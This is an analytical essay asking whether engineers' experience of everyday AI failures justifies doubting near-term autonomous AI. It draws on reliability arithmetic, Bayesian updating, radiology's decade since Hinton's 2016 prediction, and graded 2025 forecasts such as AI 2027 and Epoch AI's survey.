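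METR's trial of coding assistants is closer to a direct test, because it recorded developers' beliefs before and after several months of work. Their estimate of the time saved barely changed, but it concerned present usefulness, so it may be weak evidence about forecasts. A company whose engineers take turns on call could run a better test fairly easily by asking all of them for the same forecasts each month and checking whether their answers change after a bad shift.

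## Whether everyday failure is good evidence about the near future

If a company ran that test and found that its engineers became more cautious after a bad shift, it would know that failure affects their forecasts, but not whether it makes the forecasts more accurate. In this section, "practitioners" means engineers and other technical workers who have seen AI systems fail in use.

### The argument from experience

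Practitioners rarely spell out why failures make them doubt that AI will soon work unchecked. A fair version of the argument goes like this:

- AI systems often fail in deployment.
- The causes of these failures will outlast the next few generations of models.
- Working without a person to check each output takes reliability more than average ability.
- Claims that AI will soon work this way therefore deserve a discount.

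The conclusion concerns autonomy only, not capability.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its main economic effects to take decades. Both also worked on the Princeton study of agents (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of the argument from experience, but their view does not depend on it. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say they would expect slow change even if models kept improving quickly, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They found it strange that some readers moved towards their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, since one release is so little evidence about the long run. An engineer who gives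 up on autonomous AI after one bad night is similarly relying on too little evidence.

### Whether AI systems fail often

Engineers mostly see what breaks. Nobody opens a ticket to report that a model was right.

Suppose two models each make a million predictions a day. The first is right 99.9% of the time and the second 99.99%, so they make 1,000 and 100 mistakes a day, respectively. If users report 1% of the first model's mistakes and 10% of the second's, each model's engineer gets ten complaints a day. Neither engineer can tell from the complaints which model is better.

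The bias can also run the other way, because silent failures produce no complaints.

The better evidence that systems often fail comes from studies that counted successes as well as failures, such as the Michigan test of the first Epic Sepsis Model and the Princeton tests of agents. But Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, so "AI systems often fail" is too general to be of much use. A practitioner needs the failure rate for the kind of system she is forecasting.

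### Whether the causes will last

A better model removes some causes of failure, but it will not repair the software that feeds it data or stop spammers from changing their tactics. So an engineer who spent 2021 repairing a fraud detector probably learned something that will still be true in 2028.

Brittleness, by contrast, is a property of the model. CLIP's broader training data removed much of the accuracy loss that researchers had come to expect on distribution-shifted photographs. Karpathy's low opinion of coding agents was out of date within about two months. Experience with one generation of models is therefore a poor guide to how easily the next one will break.

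The rate of improvement may also matter more than the present level. OSWorld tests agents on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year. Someone who saw these agents fail three times out of four and expected the same a year later would have been badly wrong.

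But a fast rise in the average can still leave an agent far from reliable. On Karpathy's scale, where each "nine" cuts failures by a factor of ten, the gain was less than half a nine:

log₁₀(75.5 / 27.4) ≈ 0.44

At 0.44 nines a year, the best agent would reach 99% a little over three years later and 99.9% after about five and a half. This extrapolates from one year on one benchmark, so the dates could be well off.

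Narayanan and Kapoor call this difference the "capability-reliability gap" and explain it by comparing AlphaZero with driverless cars. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours because losing a game did no harm. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but it took more than two decades because each round put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect agents that book travel or serve customers to face a milder form of the same limit. Coding agents should face less of it because they can practise on programs that come with tests.

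They also argue that benchmark scores overstate usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at. The skills that matter most in legal practice are harder to score.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", is weaker where it argues that concern for safety slows the spread of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which did fail in roughly the way they describe. But hundreds of hospitals had switched it on before outsiders tested it, so it is a better example of how unreliable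 software can spread than of how caution slows adoption.

In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the prompt or the code. The researchers still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

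*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that although AI's effects may well be gradual at first, this does not show they will stay gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their newsletter that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### How reliable an unchecked system has to be

The reliability a system needs before people stop checking it depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the share of its outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a checker would catch, L the loss from each error that takes effect, and c the cost of checking one output. Checking prevents an average loss of p · d · L per output, so it is worth paying for only if

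p > c / (d · L)

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If an error costs $20, as misfiling a product photograph might, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 12.5%. If an error costs $100,000, checking is worthwhile until the rate falls below one in 40,000. A system that is right 90% of the time can therefore run unchecked in the first job but is far too unreliable to do so in the second.

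The premise that autonomous systems need reliability more than good average performance is true when errors have serious consequences, but fairly weak when they don't, as with spam filters.

Much valuable work can tolerate errors because a person can check the result, as defenders of today's AI often point out. Even Narayanan and Kapoor say that unreliable AI is very helpful for finding mistakes, for example when a doctor asks a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. But if a person checks every output, the system isn't autonomous, so the objection doesn't refute the argument's conclusion about autonomy.

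Checking is also less effective than it sounds. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2004 trial in which 20 specialists looked for breast cancer in X-rays using software that marked suspicious areas. They found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same X-rays without the software found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because many doctors took an unmarked X-ray to be clear. In the formula above, this lowers d, which makes checking less worthwhile and unchecked use relatively more attractive, even though the software is no safer.

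People can also supervise AI without checking every action. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a person who has to approve every action will often do so without really checking, or that the company will lose business to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns, limited access to other systems, and actions that people can reverse. An agent supervised in these ways is still autonomous in the sense used here. Their essay, the best-known sceptical one, therefore supports the view that autonomy will come slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, but gives little support to the broader view that AI will rarely work autonomously.

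American clinics already use one such arrangement. Mousa describes IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye damage without a doctor reading the image. Clinics may use it only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of that damage. It must also reject poor photographs and refer those patients to a specialist, so it needs to be reliable only on the photographs it accepts. If a clinic follows these conditions, the maker pays for harm caused by the software's mistakes.

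### How much one failure should change a forecast

Even if all three premises are broadly true, the size of the discount depends on how surprising a failure would be if autonomy were coming soon.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that AI will do most office work unchecked within five years ("soon") and that it will take longer ("late"). She expects to see everyday failures at work this year with probability 0.8 if autonomy is coming soon, and 0.95 if it is coming late. Then she sees one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "soon" becomes

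(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

The failure lowered her probability that autonomy is coming soon from 50% to 46%, because she expected to see one either way. A year without failures would have been much stronger evidence, and would have raised that probability to 80%, since such a year has a 0.2 probability if autonomy is coming soon and only 0.05 if it is late.

Ten failures would bring her probability of "soon" down to about 15% if they were independent and each had the same probabilities. But failures in one company tend to share causes, such as the same model or the same faulty data, so after the first few, another failure of the same kind should hardly change her forecast. Someone who deals with failures every week can easily count the same evidence many times.

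The result depends heavily on the 0.8. An engineer might think that if unchecked AI were really five years away, today's systems would already be fairly dependable. If she lowers the 0.8 to 0.4, one failure reduces the probability of "soon" to about 30%. The speed of recent improvement is a reason not to go that low, because a system that fails often now could be much better in five years.

People who expected rapid progress also predicted failures. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over software development in 2027 and soon afterwards becoming far more capable than people. It also predicted that the agents of 2025 would be "in practice unreliable". In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project quotes this prediction from its own scenario and judges it broadly accurate. An agent that bungled a restaurant booking in 2025 was therefore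 not evidence against the scenario, which had predicted such failures.

Other observations would distinguish the two views better. For example, the engineer might think there is a 20% chance that the same kind of failure would keep happening at the same rate through three generations of models if autonomy is coming soon, and a 60% chance if it is coming late. Seeing this happen would lower her probability that autonomy is coming soon from 50% to 25%. Practitioners are well placed to collect this evidence if they save the cases each model got wrong and rerun them on the next one.

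### Radiologists after ten years

Past forecasts are another way to judge whether caution is warranted. The most famous one that proved too bold came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said at a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as adding that it might take ten.

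Ten years later, American hospitals are short of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of radiologists has grown by about 10% over the decade and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Mousa reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year.

Gans, an economist who heard Hinton speak, separates Hinton's prediction about a task from his advice about a profession. Hinton was an expert on whether software could read images, but not on what else radiologists do or how hospitals hire. In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

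Even for image analysis, he was only partly right. Mousa writes that American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models and that some beat radiologists on benchmarks. But most of the cleared models detect only a single condition in one type of image, and their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. A radiologist told her about one model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

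Another reason hospitals still need radiologists, according to Mousa, is law and insurance. Some malpractice policies cover only diagnoses that a doctor has reviewed, and one insurer offers an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the government health programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

The other reason is that radiologists do more than read images, though this cannot be the whole explanation. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that reading took up only 36% of their time. If software had taken over all the reading and nothing else had changed, hospitals would have needed only 64% as many radiologists, or 80% after allowing for the 25% rise in caseloads that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports between 2018 and early 2025. The number of radiologists went up instead, which suggests that doctors still do most of the reading.

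Engineers who had watched X-ray models fail in new hospitals had a good reason to doubt Hinton's prediction about radiologists. But they learned nothing from those failures about malpractice insurance or Medicare's payment rules, which may have mattered just as much, so they could have been right partly by luck.

Gans thinks radiology should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers, since it looked like one of the most exposed jobs. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* disagrees, because radiologists have unusual legal protection. Most programmers have no insurer or regulator requiring a person to sign their work. Radiology is therefore better evidence about medicine and other heavily regulated work than about office jobs in general.

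The argument continues in radiology too. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace a great many radiologists now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* rejects his claim and says that AI is not ready to replace them in any meaningful way.

### Forecasts for 2025

Business leaders also made bold forecasts for 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, promised that ChatGPT would fill in online forms and book restaurants. The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) quotes both. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human was "mostly false", according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

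*AI 2027* is a better test because it made many numerical forecasts. In early 2026, its authors found that progress on these had been about 65% as fast as predicted. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

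The 65% depends on how the AI Futures Project combined its results. It averaged within each category and then across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The project was also grading its own predictions, though it may have been too harsh in one respect. Before METR's trial came out, it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, and it says this error made later progress look worse than it was.

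At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would become about 32 (21 / 0.65). That is a delay of about 11 months, so the rapid advances expected in early 2027 would begin around the end of that year. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put the start in mid-2028. Their forecast overestimated progress, but it was still far closer to the result than a forecast of little progress would have been.

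Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It was not an average of the group's views, and Lifland's own median for full automation of coding is in the early 2030s. The group's forecasts moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

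A survey run at about the start of 2025 offers a check on a larger group. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
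|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Even these unusually bold forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI thinks that explains only part of the error.

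People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later, so the scores could not be used to tell which group was right about the longer run. Someone can expect high scores and still doubt that they will lead to much useful work.

More cautious experts have made larger errors. A Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, and a model nearly matched the predicted value more than seven months early. Earlier, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra underestimated how quickly better methods would reduce the computing power needed for a given result. She assumed progress of 30% a year, but the true figure was 200%, according to a retrospective on her work quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a gain of about 4 times, and 200% a year to a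 gain of 243 times.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. Researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task at that level, while many remained to be found for the newest systems. She judged the newest models by an older one, the same mistake that critics attribute to practitioners.

### Caution about use and caution about benchmarks

Many of the failed forecasts on the bold side were about how people would use AI, and most of the clear errors on the cautious side were about what it could do. The main cases look like this:

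| Forecast | About | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis by about 2020 | Use | Too bold |
| Software in place of radiologists | Use | Too bold |
| Time saved by coding assistants in early 2025 | Use | Too bold |
| Agents changing companies' output in 2025 | Use | Probably too bold |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Use | Too cautious |
| SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Benchmark | Too bold |
| RE-Bench and FrontierMath in 2025 | Benchmark | About right |
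| Cybench and OSWorld in 2025 | Benchmark | Too cautious |
| METR's 80% horizon in 2026 | Benchmark | Too cautious |

Kokotajlo's record fits the same pattern. In 2021 he wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would be like. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They also say he got the social effects wrong, and he has accepted that criticism.

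A plausible reason for the pattern is that a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by itself, but deploying a driverless taxi or an automated diagnosis also requires customers, insurers and regulators to agree.

But the sample is much too small to establish this. Four of the five forecasts about use were too bold, and four or more would be too bold about 19% of the time even if each forecast were equally likely to err in either direction. The cases are also not a random sample. People remember Hinton's remark because it was so wrong, and few people record dull forecasts that came true.

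The difference may also come from how far ahead people were looking. The forecasts about taxis and radiologists covered roughly five to ten years, while all those about benchmarks covered about a year. The one clear case of a short-term forecast about wide commercial use is revenue, which forecasters underestimated. One of the graders later commented on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of *AI 2027*'s predictions.

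These cases also don't test practitioners' caution directly, because none of them compares forecasts by people who had dealt with many failures against forecasts by similar people who had not. The developers in METR's trial stayed too optimistic despite months with an unreliable assistant. The record gives some reason to add years to a confident forecast of when AI will be widely used in risky or regulated work, but no reason to assume that models will keep failing at the tasks they fail at today.

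### Unreliable systems can still do serious harm

Unreliable AI can still be very dangerous, though some people who think AI is unreliable also think it poses little danger. A tool that fails too often for a hospital can still be useful to an attacker, who may need it to work only once. If a program finds a way into a company's network on 5% of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

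Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They oppose most restrictions on releasing models, but agree that misuse is a real risk and want governments to invest in society's defences.

Unreliable systems also create a risk of accidents, since organisations may install them widely, as hospitals did with the first Epic Sepsis Model. An engineer who doubts that an agent is reliable has good reason to worry about what her company will connect it to.
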